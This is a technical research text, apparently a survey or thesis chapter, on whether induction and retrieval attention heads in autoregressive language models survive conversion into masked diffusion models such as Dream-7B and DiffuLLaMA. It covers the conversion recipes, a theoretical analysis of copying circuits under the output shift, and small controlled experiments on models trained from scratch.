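# Whether In-Context Mechanisms Survive Converting Autoregressive Language Models into Diffusion Language Models

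## Background: converted diffusion models and the mechanisms that use the prompt

A diffusion language model writes text by filling in blanks over several rounds. Most language models instead write one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, from left to right. Training a diffusion model from scratch is expensive, so several groups retrain an existing left-to-right model to fill in blanks. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Huawei made Dream-7B this way, starting from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model.

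Researchers have found small sets of attention heads in left-to-right models that locate something in the prompt and copy it into the output. Retraining such a model as a diffusion model changes both which tokens these heads can attend to and what the model has to predict, so the same heads may no longer do the copying.

### Next-token prediction and masked denoising

An autoregressive model, the left-to-right sort, splits the probability of a text into a chain of guesses, each conditioned on the tokens before it:

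$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p_\theta(x^n\mid x^1,\dots,x^{n-1})$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this product, so every token in a training text supplies one prediction to score. The network makes all of these predictions in a single pass, which works only because attention is causal. Each position can use information from itself and from positions to its left, but not from positions to its right, which include the token being predicted.

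A masked diffusion model learns a different exercise. For each training text the procedure draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1 and, with probability $t$, replaces each token by a mask symbol. The network receives the damaged text, usually with attention running in both directions, and predicts the original token at every masked position. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, write the loss as

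$$L(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,x_t}\;w(t)\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_t^n\ \text{is masked}]\,\log p_\theta(x_0^n\mid x_t)$$

where $x_0$ is the clean text, $x_t$ the damaged one and $w(t)$ a weight. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 at masked positions and 0 elsewhere, so the model earns nothing for reproducing tokens it can already see.

Under the masking schedule described above, the weight is $w(t)=1/t$. In a text of 1,000 tokens, about 100 are masked at $t=0.1$ and about 900 at $t=0.9$. Dividing by $t$ makes the expected total weight 1,000 in both cases, so each masked token counts nine times as much at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so it can train a model to generate text as well as fill in masked tokens.

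Generation runs the damage backwards. The sampler puts a row of masks after the prompt. In each denoising step the model predicts all the masked positions at once, and the sampler fixes some of the predictions and leaves the other positions masked for the next step. An invented six-word sentence might come out like this:

```
start    ____  ____  ____    ____    ____  ____
step 1   The   ____  ____    ____    in    ____
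step 2   The   ____  bridge  ____    in    March
step 3   The   old   bridge  closed  in    March
```

At step 3 the model chooses "old" with "bridge" already visible to its right, whereas an autoregressive model must choose "old" before it generates "bridge". The user sets the number of steps. To lower the masked share from $t$ to $s$ in one step, the sampler reveals each masked token with probability $(t-s)/t$. With four equal steps, this probability is 1/4, then 1/3, then 1/2, then 1. Other orders are also possible, and Dream's settings range from nearly left-to-right to fully random.

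### How a conversion works

Both losses are cross-entropies, which score the probability that the network gives to the true token. They differ in the context the network may use, which positions count, and how those positions are weighted. *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models* (Gong, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares the two losses and concludes that an autoregressive checkpoint can be trained further on the masked loss instead of starting over. Here, "conversion" means this further training, which papers also call adaptation or diffusion post-training. The checkpoint is the parent, and the resulting diffusion model is its descendant.

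Gong and colleagues converted GPT-2 models into diffusion models called DiffuGPT, and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model into DiffuLLaMA. Their method combines a new loss with two other components.

One is the passage from causal to two-way attention. The recipe opens the connections to the right gradually, which the literature calls mask annealing. *UNIFUSION* (2026), a later recipe for a variant of diffusion that corrupts text with random tokens, gives an explicit formula for such a schedule. At training update $k$, every connection to the left stays open, and each connection to the right opens with probability

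$$\gamma_k=\min\{1,\;k/K_{\text{ann}}\}$$

where $K_{\text{ann}}$ is the length of the annealing phase. Halfway through it, each position can see about half of the text to its right. From update $K_{\text{ann}}$ onwards attention is fully two-way.

The other part is the output shift. In an autoregressive model, the hidden state at position $i-1$ (the vector the last layer outputs there) predicts the token at position $i$. A diffusion model trained from scratch would normally predict a masked token at the token's own position. Gong and colleagues kept the parent's convention, so in "The ____ bridge" the hidden state at "The" predicts the blank. The shift determines the position where a copying mechanism has to put its result, so it matters for whether a parent's circuit can keep working.

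Their ablation, which removed one ingredient at a time, suggests that the shift matters far more than the annealing. Starting from the small GPT-2, the full recipe scored 45.4, compared with 43.3 without annealing and 33.5 without the shift. For the 7B model, the team skipped annealing and switched to two-way attention at once, although later papers describe DiffuLLaMA as an annealed model. The main text gives 60 billion training tokens for DiffuLLaMA, while the appendix gives 65 billion.

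Dream-7B follows the same plan with a stronger parent, Qwen2.5-7B, and much more training. It has exactly the same configuration as its parent, and Ye and colleagues kept the output shift to avoid disrupting what the parent's representations already encode. They trained it on 580 billion tokens of text, mathematics and code, all from public datasets. This is roughly nine times as many tokens as DiffuLLaMA was trained on, but only about 3 percent of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5.

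Dream's own addition concerns the weight in the loss. In the standard objective all masked tokens in a text share the weight $w(t)$, even though a blank between two visible words is easier than a blank in the middle of a long gap. Ye and colleagues replace it with a weight for each token, a scheme they call context-adaptive noise rescheduling:

$$w(t,x_t,n)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i\ \text{is not masked}]\;\mathrm{Geo}(p,\,|n-i|-1)$$

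$\mathrm{Geo}$ is the geometric distribution, $p(1-p)^{|n-i|-1}$, which shrinks with the distance between the masked position $n$ and a visible position $i$. With $p=0.5$, for example, two visible neighbours, one on each side of a masked position, contribute $\tfrac12(0.5+0.5)=0.5$ to its weight. If those two tokens were each three positions away, they would contribute 0.125. Training therefore gives more weight to masked positions with visible tokens nearby. The weight does not depend on whether the missing token also appears far back in the text, which is the case that copying heads handle.

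Ye and colleagues also tested how much the parent's weights help. They trained two 1B diffusion models on 200 billion tokens each, one starting from LLaMA3.2-1B and the other from random weights. The converted model's loss started high because of the jump from causal to full attention, but it stayed below the other model's throughout. They report that the size of this advantage depended on the learning rate. Too high a rate quickly degraded the left-to-right knowledge in the initial weights, and too low a rate kept the model from learning to denoise. The converted model therefore keeps something useful from its parent, at least for a while, but a loss curve cannot show whether that includes any particular attention head.

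The last training stage fine-tuned Dream to follow instructions, masking only the response. The prompt stayed whole, as it does when someone uses the model. During the main training, a mask could land anywhere, including on text the model would need to copy to fill a later blank.

### A common route

Several other papers also convert autoregressive models into diffusion models. *TESS 2* (2025), developed in parallel, uses nearly the same techniques, including full two-way attention and the one-token shift, and finds that the shift makes training converge faster. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) also keeps the shift and switches a Qwen-style model to two-way attention. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) converts Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and openPangu-7B.

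In the largest case, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) converted two models of the Ling family into diffusion models with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. It used block diffusion, in which a model produces blocks of text from left to right but denoises the tokens inside each block together. An autoregressive model is the case where each block is one token long. Bie and colleagues raised the block size from 1 through 4, 32 and 64 to 4,096, where one block spans the whole training sequence. They trained at length at that size, then shrank the blocks again for faster generation. Unlike Dream, the finished models therefore do not attend in both directions across the entire text, which matters when comparing their circuits with Dream's.

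*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, October 2026) describes starting from an autoregressive model as common practice. Its experiments cover Dream, DreamReasoner, DiffuCoder, Dream-Coder, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion and DiffusionGemma.

The standard comparison for converted models is LLaDA-8B, which was trained from scratch. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as an 8-billion-parameter model that never uses a causal mask and was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. (LLaDA2.0 descends from the Ling models, not from LLaDA.) Dream beats LLaDA-8B on most standard benchmarks, including the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, where it scores 77.2 against 70.9. Ye and colleagues point out that Dream needed only a quarter of the data, but this counts only the diffusion training, and Dream also draws on what Qwen2.5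 had already learned. However, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a newer 8B model, also trained from scratch, with a higher average score than both LLaDA and Dream.

LLaDA-8B is also useful here because it was trained from scratch as a diffusion model. Any copying mechanism inside it must have developed under the masked objective, which gives an idea of what diffusion training builds without an autoregressive model to start from.

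### Attention heads and the residual stream

All the models above are transformers. The vocabulary for their internal mechanisms comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study by the AI company Anthropic of very small models with one or two attention layers.

Each position in the text has a vector that starts as the representation of its token. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result back to it. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. A layer can write information into some directions of the vector, and the information stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it.

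Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. A layer has many of them, they work in parallel, and their outputs simply add up. For a residual vector $x_j$ at each position $j$, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}\big(x^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kx\big)$$

In this formula, the query-key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head attends. The better the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, the larger the share $A_{ij}$ of $i$'s attention that goes to $j$. The value-output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head carries over from the positions it attends to, and in which form it writes that into the stream at $i$. The two pairs of matrices can vary independently, so a head may still attend to the right place but write something that no later component can use.

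Conversion first changes the $A_{ij}$ term in the formula. Causal attention forces $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever $j$ lies to the right of $i$, and conversion removes that restriction. Every head therefore divides its attention among more positions before training starts to change the four weight matrices, which are still identical to the parent's.

### The induction circuit

The best-understood mechanism that uses the prompt is the induction circuit. Suppose a text contains a token A followed by B, and later A turns up again:

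A B … A

B is a sensible guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues found that models with two attention layers make this guess with a pair of heads, and that models with one attention layer never develop such a pair.

In an earlier layer of the circuit, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. The position of B therefore contains the information that the preceding token was A. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second A matches keys at positions whose preceding token was A. The key at B matches because of the information the previous-token head added, so the induction head attends to B. Its value-output part then copies the identity of B into the residual stream at the second A, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

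Two features of the circuit matter for conversion. The induction head depends on another head's output, so damage to either head breaks the circuit. The circuit also produces its prediction at the position of the second A, one place to the left of the predicted token. This position suits a model that predicts the next token, but a diffusion model needs the output shift to use the prediction.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this account into a definition that also works for large models. They test heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens, so the model cannot rely on memorized phrases. A head counts as an induction head if it shows prefix matching, meaning that it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and copying, meaning that its output raises the score of the token it attends to. On ordinary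 text, the same heads help the model continue "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat on the mat".

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which they define as predicting late tokens in a text better than early ones. They measured this as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th. Across 34 transformers and more than 50,000 head ablations, they found that induction heads form early in training, at the same time as this measure improves sharply. In small models, removing the heads eliminated much of the in-context learning. They acknowledge that the evidence for large models is mostly correlational, so their proposal remains a hypothesis there. Few-shot performance that survives conversion is therefore weak evidence about the converted model's induction heads.

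Induction heads also differ in what they copy. Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time, which a model needs to reproduce a string of nonsense. Concept-level induction heads attend to the ends of multi-token words and carry over whole words with their meaning, which lets a model translate or paraphrase.

### Retrieval heads

Induction heads need a repeated pattern, but a question about a long document may share little wording with the sentence that answers it. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that copy from the document in this situation.

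Their test hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long irrelevant text, the haystack, and asks a question that only the needle answers. One needle recommends eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. While the model writes its answer, one checks for every head which input token receives most of its attention. If that token lies in the needle and is the very token the model is now producing, the head has copied it. The retrieval score of head $h$ for a needle $k$ is

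$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

with $g_h$ the set of tokens that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 trials with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. The definition is still in use; *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) restates it almost unchanged.

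Only about 3 to 6 percent of heads passed the threshold, in models from four families. When Wu and colleagues switched off the top 50, about 5 percent of all heads, every model's needle score fell below 50, while switching off random heads did much less harm. The models still wrote fluent sentences, but they made the answer up. With only some of the heads switched off, they gave partial answers that mentioned, for example, the sandwich but not the park.

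The score is defined for a model that generates one token at a time. A diffusion model can fix several tokens in one step, and a masked position has attention patterns at every step before its token is settled. Applying the score to Dream therefore requires choosing the step at which to measure it. It also requires choosing the position to measure from, because Dream's output shift means that each token is predicted from the state one position to its left.

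### Inherited, rebuilt or lost

After conversion, a mechanism from the parent model is inherited if the same components still perform its function, rebuilt if different components now perform it, and lost if no component does.

The same components can be compared before and after conversion because conversion does not change the architecture. Dream-7B has the same layers and heads as Qwen2.5-7B, so each head in the parent has a counterpart at the same place in the descendant. If the counterpart of a parent's induction head still shows prefix matching and copying, and ablating it (replacing its output with zero or an average) still ruins the copying of repeated sequences, the head is inherited. If ablating it makes no difference but ablating some other head does, the model has rebuilt the mechanism. The model copies correctly in both cases, so its behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. A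 circuit can also be partly inherited and partly rebuilt, for instance when the old previous-token head now feeds a new induction head.

Wu and colleagues compared the retrieval scores of base models with those of variants trained further for longer contexts, for chat, or as a mixture of experts. The scores correlated above 0.8 between a base model and its variants and below 0.1 between unrelated families. Further training therefore tends to leave retrieval heads where they were, which is a precedent for converted models inheriting them. But all of these variants were still autoregressive and used causal attention, and conversion changes both properties.

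Whether these mechanisms survive conversion determines whether findings about a parent model are useful for its descendant. Finding a model's retrieval heads takes hundreds of long-context trials, and tracing a whole circuit takes more. Wu and colleagues expect such findings to help reduce hallucination and compress the memory a model keeps of its context, where dropping the wrong heads reduces factual accuracy. If conversion preserves the heads, a list made for Qwen2.5-7B can be used for Dream-7B after a quick check. If the descendant has rebuilt them, the old list identifies the wrong heads, and a monitoring or compression tool based on it could fail unnoticed because the model would still retrieve well by other means.

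Qin and colleagues give one reason to expect that much of the parent's organization survives conversion. They scaled the weight difference between Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version and added it to Dream-7B, with no further training. Dream's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose by 19.4 points. The adjustment was derived from the causal parent, so it would hardly have helped if conversion had rearranged the whole network.

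In a more controlled test, they fine-tuned parent and descendant on the same 100,000 mathematics problems. The two weight changes were almost unrelated in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.009, but within Dream they shifted the final-layer representations in noticeably similar ways. Because quite different weight changes can have similar effects, comparing weights would be a poor test of whether a circuit is still there. Determining what happened to particular heads requires observing what they do when the model runs.

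## Theory: what conversion should do to an induction head

The induction circuit has been described precisely enough to predict what conversion should do to it. The argument below is based on that description and uses invented tokens and scores. Only the results credited to a named paper are findings.

Take a text that contains the tokens A B C at one place (the source) and repeats them at another place with the middle token masked:

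```
source               blank
A   B   C    ...     A   ____   C
```

The correct token for the blank is B. In the parent, the previous-token head in effect labels the source B as "comes after A", and the induction head at the second A uses this label to find B and copy it.

### Where the model makes its prediction

With the output shift, the model predicts the blank from the second A's position, where the parent's circuit already produces B. The second A is visible, so the induction head can still form its query from A's embedding, and no part of the circuit has to move to another position.

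Without the shift, the model predicts the blank from the state at the blank itself. The parent's induction head can't help there at first, because it builds its query from the current token, and every masked position has the same embedding whatever surrounds it. Information about A has to reach the blank before any head can match it.

The previous-token head could supply that information. It attends mostly by position, so it should also work at a blank and label it "comes after A". The induction head's query matrix would then have to read this label instead of the token's embedding, while the key and copying matrices could stay the same. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, found this kind of query in small diffusion models trained from scratch.

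A converted model could instead leave the old circuit running at the second A and use a new head in a later layer to carry the result one position to the right, into the blank. The parent's induction head would still be essential for copying and would count as inherited. This takes three attention layers in sequence, well within the depth of a 7B model.

*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) proves that a shifted transformer, which predicts each token from the position to its left, can express every masked diffusion model that an unshifted transformer can. This requires the text to begin with a special start token, because a blank in first place would otherwise have no state to its left. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not how far they are from the parent model's. That distance determines whether training keeps a circuit or builds another.

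Conversion recipes differ on whether to keep the shift. *UNIFUSION* keeps it, as do Dream and DiffuLLaMA, and uses it to turn GPT-2's next-token output into a prediction of the clean token. *Efficient-DLM* (Fu, Whalen and colleagues, 2025) and *BYOD* (Kuiper and Bagheri, 2026) drop it. *BYOD* converts four instruction-tuned models by training only matrices added to the query and value projections. A result about induction heads in Dream may therefore not hold for these unshifted models, even those that also have a Qwen parent. *Reconsidering Positional Supervision in Masked Diffusion Language Model Training* (2026) leaves Dream out of an experiment on small position errors because Dream's shift carries over a left-to-right bias from the parent.

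### Four arrangements of clue and source

An induction head compares a description in its query with one in the key at the source. Suppose the visible clue is $d$ places from the blank, with $d=-1$ for the left neighbour and $d=+1$ for the right. The key at the source B must then describe the token $d$ places from B. Without the shift, the head forms its query at the blank, so the query must also describe the token $d$ places away. With the shift, the head forms its query one place to the left of the blank, where the same token is $d+1$ places away.

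| Arrangement | New parts needed with the shift | New parts needed without the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left neighbour visible | None | A query that reads the previous-token label, or a head that carries the result to the blank |
| Left neighbour masked, right neighbour visible | Heads that read one and two places to the right | A head that reads one place to the right, and a query that uses it |
| Both neighbours masked | Heads that read more distant clues | Heads that read more distant clues |
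| Source to the right of the blank, left neighbour visible | Perhaps only an adjustment for distance | The same adjustment, plus the parts in the first row |

When the left neighbour is visible, $d+1$ is zero under the shift. The query then only has to describe the token at its own position, which the embedding already does, so an inherited circuit is enough. The indirect-object task, in which a model completes a short story with the right name, is an easy case of this general kind because the text to the left determines the answer. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) used this task to compare Dream and DiffuLLaMA with their autoregressive parents.

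If the left neighbour is masked and only C is visible, the source B needs a label meaning "comes before C". Only a next-token head can write that label, and the parent model could not have learned one because causal attention stops every head from reading the token to its right. Without the shift, a single next-token head can label both the source and the blank. With the shift, the prediction comes from the masked position left of the blank, which is two positions to the left of C, so the model needs a second head that reads two positions ahead. The shift therefore makes this arrangement harder, although it makes the first one easier.

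Fu and colleagues have a similar explanation for why their models did better without the shift. They hypothesize that predicting the token after a masked position requires the model to do two tasks, working out the masked token and then its successor. They did not test this on particular heads.

When both of a blank's neighbours are masked, the parent's circuit has nothing to match. Heads that read two or more places back may help if the parent has them. The sampler can also avoid the problem by filling a neighbouring blank first. In a newly started response, the first blank directly follows the visible prompt, so a shifted model could copy a whole passage with the parent's circuit by filling one token per step from left to right. But if it fills ten adjacent blanks in one step, nine of them have no visible left neighbour. If a converted model relies on an inherited circuit, its exact copying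 should therefore get worse as it fills more adjacent tokens per step.

Copying from a source to the right of the blank may need the least new machinery, even though the parent could never attend to the right. The previous-token head attends left from the source B and labels it "comes after A", wherever B is. The query at the visible A is also unchanged, so the two match once attention to the right is allowed. The main uncertainty is how the induction head handles position, because the parent's training never set its scores for tokens to the right of the query, and they may be wrong at first. If only the right neighbour of the blank is visible, the model also needs a next-token head, whichever side the source is on.

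Training does not present these clues equally often. At masking rate $t$, a blank has a visible left neighbour with probability $1-t$, only a visible right neighbour with probability $t(1-t)$, and neither with probability $t^2$. The standard loss gives every masking rate the same total weight, so the three shares of the loss weight are

$$\int_0^1(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac12,\qquad \int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac16,\qquad \int_0^1 t^2\,dt=\tfrac13.$$

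Under Dream's context-adaptive weights, with $p=0.5$ and a long text, the shares become 62.5, 22.5 and 15 percent. Most of Dream's training signal would then come from blanks where the parent's circuit is already usable. This is a reason to expect a shifted model to keep the circuit, although training on the remaining blanks still favors a more general mechanism.

### Results that bear on these cases

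If the shift keeps the parent's copying circuit usable, a shifted model should have an advantage early in conversion. The GPT-2 ablation by Gong and colleagues and the faster convergence that *TESS 2* reports are both consistent with this prediction.

Fu and colleagues found the opposite after longer training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 50 billion tokens and averaged its scores on six coding and mathematics tests. With fully two-way attention, the average was 18.10 with the shift and 19.29 without it. When attention was two-way only within blocks of 16 tokens, with clean text before each block, the average was 37.69 with the shift and 38.41 without it. The differences are small, and in the fully two-way models the GSM8K score was slightly higher with the shift.

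The two sets of results would be consistent if the shift gives an early advantage that disappears by 50 billion tokens of training. The results in *BlockVLA* (2026), on a model that controls a robot, fit that explanation poorly. After 5,000 training steps, the robot succeeded in 51.2 percent of trials with the shift and 59.6 percent without it. By 40,000 steps, the rates were 94.2 percent with the shift and 95.8 percent without it. The unshifted model's lead was therefore larger early in training, when, according to the theory, the shift should help most. But robot actions may gain little from circuits that copy text, so this is stronger evidence against the shift as a general rule than against the argument about induction heads. None of these comparisons measures copying separately.

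Kuiper and Bagheri ran a test close to the fourth arrangement. The model had to fill the blank in "Answer: ____. COPY: apple." with the word that appears later. Adding this clue changed the top prediction on every item in all their converted models, so information did flow from right to left. Exact copying was much less uniform:

| Model | Exact copies |
|---|---|
| Converted Gemma 2 9B | 100% |
| Converted Ministral 8B | 100% |
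| Converted Llama 3.1 8B, 25,000 updates | 90% |
| Converted Llama 3.1 8B, 50,000 updates | 70% |
| Converted Qwen2.5 7B | 20% |
| LLaDA-8B, trained from scratch | 100% |

The Qwen result suggests that letting a model attend to later tokens does not guarantee that copying will work, and the Llama result suggests that more training does not always help. However, the prompt includes an explicit instruction to copy the word after "COPY:", so a model can succeed by following it without using an induction head. The Qwen score is also weak evidence about Dream, which kept the shift, updated all its weights and trained on several thousand times as many tokens.

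### The blank as a false match

With two-way attention, the induction head's query at the second A should match the blank as well as the source B, because both come after an A and the previous-token head should therefore give them the same label. This false match could not occur in the parent, where causal attention prevented the second A from attending to the position on its right.

Dropping the shift leaves the problem in place. The query then sits at the blank and encodes what surrounds it, so the blank matches itself. Even causal attention would allow this, because it lets every position attend to itself.

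The size of the effect follows from the softmax. Let $m$ be the logit (the score before the softmax) of the true source, $m-\delta$ the logit of the blank, and $N$ the number of other tokens, each with logit 0. The true source receives the share

$$a=\frac{e^m}{e^m+e^{m-\delta}+N}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta}+Ne^{-m}}.$$

The parent has no term for the blank, so with $m=8$ and $N=100$ the source receives $e^8/(e^8+100)\approx2981/3081\approx0.97$ of the attention. When the blank matches as well as the source ($\delta=0$), the source's share falls to $2981/6062\approx0.49$. Adding 100 unrelated tokens on the right instead would lower it only to 0.94. Sharpening the head by raising $m$ would not help, because it strengthens both matches equally and the source's share never exceeds one half.

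Suppose full attention to B would raise B's output logit by 10. The increase then falls from about 9.7 to 4.9. If the head copies nothing relevant from the blank, this cuts B's odds against any particular rival by a factor of more than 100. B could still be the top prediction, but many samplers, including the one Kuiper and Bagheri use, keep only the most confident predictions and mask the rest again, so B may not be kept until a later step.

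Inexact matches lose more attention. In a hypothetical example, a head adds 4 to the logit for each of two matching context tokens, and a source shares only one of them with the blank. The parent gives this source 0.35 of its attention. In the converted model, the blank matches its own context perfectly and scores 8, which reduces the source's share to 0.02.

A small change to the mask embedding could repair this. Leaving normalization aside, the blank's key is a sum of contributions, one from the "comes after A" label and one from the mask embedding. If training gives the mask embedding a component that lowers the match logit, the true source recovers:

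| Blank's match logit | Attention on the true source |
|---|---|
| 8 (no repair) | 0.49 |
| 6 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.97 |

Every masked position receives the same embedding, so one learned vector could repair many induction heads if their queries share a component that it can oppose. It would also suppress other blanks that follow an earlier A and have nothing to copy. With one such blank besides the one being predicted, the token to be copied gets only 0.33 of the attention without the repair. In a shifted model, the previous-token head could instead stop labelling blanks. In an unshifted model, the query may depend on that label, so a change to the key is more likely.

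If this is right, copying should drop as soon as attention becomes bidirectional, then recover early in training while the induction head's own weights barely change. One could test this by measuring, before and after the recovery, the attention that reaches the blank from the second A, or from the blank itself in an unshifted model. Catruna and Radoi measure attention from blanks to their neighbours and to the source, but not from a blank to itself.

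*PreDiff-LM* (2026) keeps attention causal inside the prompt and makes it bidirectional only for the text to be generated. A visible A at the end of the prompt cannot attend to the blank after it, so a shifted model using this scheme would avoid the false match for the first blank, but not for later ones. The scheme lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 34.1 to 28.7 in a matched comparison, but many factors other than induction heads could explain the drop.

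*Don't Retrain, Align* adds a loss that pulls the converted model's hidden states towards those of the frozen parent at every layer and position. The parent reads the clean text with causal attention, so its state at the second A contains the copied B without interference from any blank. This loss therefore penalizes the damage a false match does at the second A, in addition to any penalty from the denoising loss.

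The converted models of Kuiper and Bagheri cannot use the simplest repair, because their conversion recipe freezes the embeddings and key matrices. The recipe also uses an existing vocabulary token as the mask, the word "MASK" in three of the four models, so a copying head that attends to the blank may at first promote that word. Training the value matrices could remove the unwanted copy, or make earlier heads write something at the blank that changes its key so that the copying head attends to it less. *UNIFUSION*'s random-token diffusion has no mask symbol to adjust, so the model must detect that a token is wrong before it can keep an induction head from copying it.

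## Small controlled models: the induction circuit that denoising produces

If conversion destroys the parent's induction circuit, the model has to learn a new one under the masked objective. Catruna and Radoi show what such a circuit can look like. They trained small diffusion models from random weights and traced how these models copy. For comparison, they trained autoregressive models that differed only in the objective and the attention mask.

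### The models and the copying test

The models have one, two or three attention layers with 16 heads each and no MLPs, the layers that hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Catruna and Radoi trained each model for 250,000 steps on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and repeated the main runs with three random seeds. Each step used 128 sequences of 512 tokens, so a full run processed about 16 billion tokens. The diffusion models predict each masked token at its own position, without the output shift that Dream and DiffuLLaMA use.

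Like Olsson and colleagues, they tested the models on repeated random tokens, here 256 tokens followed by the same 256. In forward induction the blank is in the second copy and its source is to the left, while in reverse induction the blank is in the first copy and its source is to the right.

The score is the log probability of the correct token minus its log probability in a control sequence that has the same masks but no repetition. It is in nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so one extra nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. Catruna and Radoi averaged it over 3,328 masked tokens in each direction. The autoregressive models received the same sequences without masks and predicted the same tokens from the tokens to their left, so they have only a forward score.

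### When induction appears

One-layer models of both types showed almost no induction throughout training. The deeper models changed abruptly from almost none to strong induction after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 steps, the diffusion models earlier than the autoregressive ones. Olsson and colleagues had seen the same kind of change in autoregressive models with more than one layer.

The need for a second layer fits how induction works, since one layer has to label the tokens before another can match the labels. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer can do induction only if its size (heads times embedding dimension times bits of precision) grows in proportion to the length of the text. Their attention formula has no causal mask, so this requirement also holds for attention in both directions.

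However, the proof does not explain why these particular models failed. They have 16 heads and 512 dimensions, so their size is at least 8,192, well above the bound for 512 tokens. A one-layer solution may therefore exist that training did not find.

At 65,536 tokens per step, the circuit appeared after about 0.5 to 1.6 billion tokens. The conversions that produced DiffuLLaMA and Dream both used far more, so they may have been long enough to build an induction circuit from scratch. This comparison is rough because a 7B model trains with different settings and sequence lengths. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a simplified transformer the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

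### Copying from either side

At the end of training, the two-layer diffusion models scored 4.13 nats on forward induction and 4.07 on reverse induction, a difference well within the variation between seeds. One would expect this symmetry because training masks every position independently, so a masked position is as likely to have only its right neighbour visible as only its left.

A score of 4.13 means that repetition made the correct token about 62 times as probable, in the geometric mean. This effect is large but far from perfect copying. If the test tokens are drawn uniformly from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, a model without the repetition can give the correct token a geometric-mean probability of at most 1 in 50,000, so repetition would raise it to at most about 0.1 percent. The average may combine blanks that the model fills confidently with others that it misses altogether.

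Catruna and Radoi then varied which of the eight nearest tokens, four on each side, stayed visible. They kept the source copy visible and adjusted distant masks so that the total number of masks stayed the same. With only the four left neighbours visible, the two-layer diffusion model scored 2.23, below the autoregressive model's 3.46. With all eight visible, it scored 4.39, close to the sum of its two one-sided scores. The diffusion model therefore copies better than the autoregressive model only because it has more context to match.

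Part of this gap could arise because the diffusion model trains on fewer predictions that can use the left neighbour. The autoregressive model learns from a prediction at every position, while the masking schedule hides only a little over a third of the tokens on average, and many of those have no visible left neighbour. But induction scores peaked around step 150,000, so more training would probably not have closed the gap. The diffusion model may also copy less well from the left because some of its induction heads match the right neighbour instead.

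If conversion replaced the parent model's circuit with one of this kind, the converted model could get somewhat worse at continuing a repeated passage from left to right and better at filling gaps. Overall copying accuracy might not show either change.

### The two-way circuit

To find the heads responsible, Catruna and Radoi replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over non-repeated sequences. They used versions of the diffusion models without LayerNorm, a rescaling step that makes it hard to separate the contributions of different heads. To remove LayerNorm, they replaced its varying scale with a constant, folded the constant into the weights and fine-tuned the models briefly. This hardly changed the two-layer models' perplexity, but it lowered their forward score from 4.13 to 3.67.

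In the first layer, two heads stood out. One attends from the blank to the token on its left, and the other to the token on its right. In the second layer, four or five induction heads attend from the blank to the source. The same organization appeared in all six models, although the heads responsible were in different places:

| Measurement | Three two-layer models | Three three-layer models |
|---|---|---|
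| Forward score, in nats | 3.54–3.88 | 4.51–4.73 |
| Reverse score, in nats | 3.70–3.84 | 4.48–4.85 |
| Drop without the main previous-token head | 2.07–2.47 | 3.00–3.30 |
| Drop without the main next-token head | 1.62–2.11 | 2.16–3.30 |
| Share of an induction head's attention on the source | 0.25–0.56 | 0.44–0.70 |

The next-highest head in the second layer gave the source only about 0.03 of its attention. In some models, the two ablation drops add up to more than the whole score because removing either head disrupts the same copying step. Models with a third layer also have weaker heads there that resemble induction heads, but most of the copying still goes through the first two layers.

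The denoising circuit differs from the autoregressive one mainly in how the induction head forms its query. In the two-layer autoregressive model that Elhage and colleagues examined, only the key depended substantially on an earlier head. In the denoising circuit, an earlier head also has to help form the query at a blank, as the theory predicts for models without the output shift.

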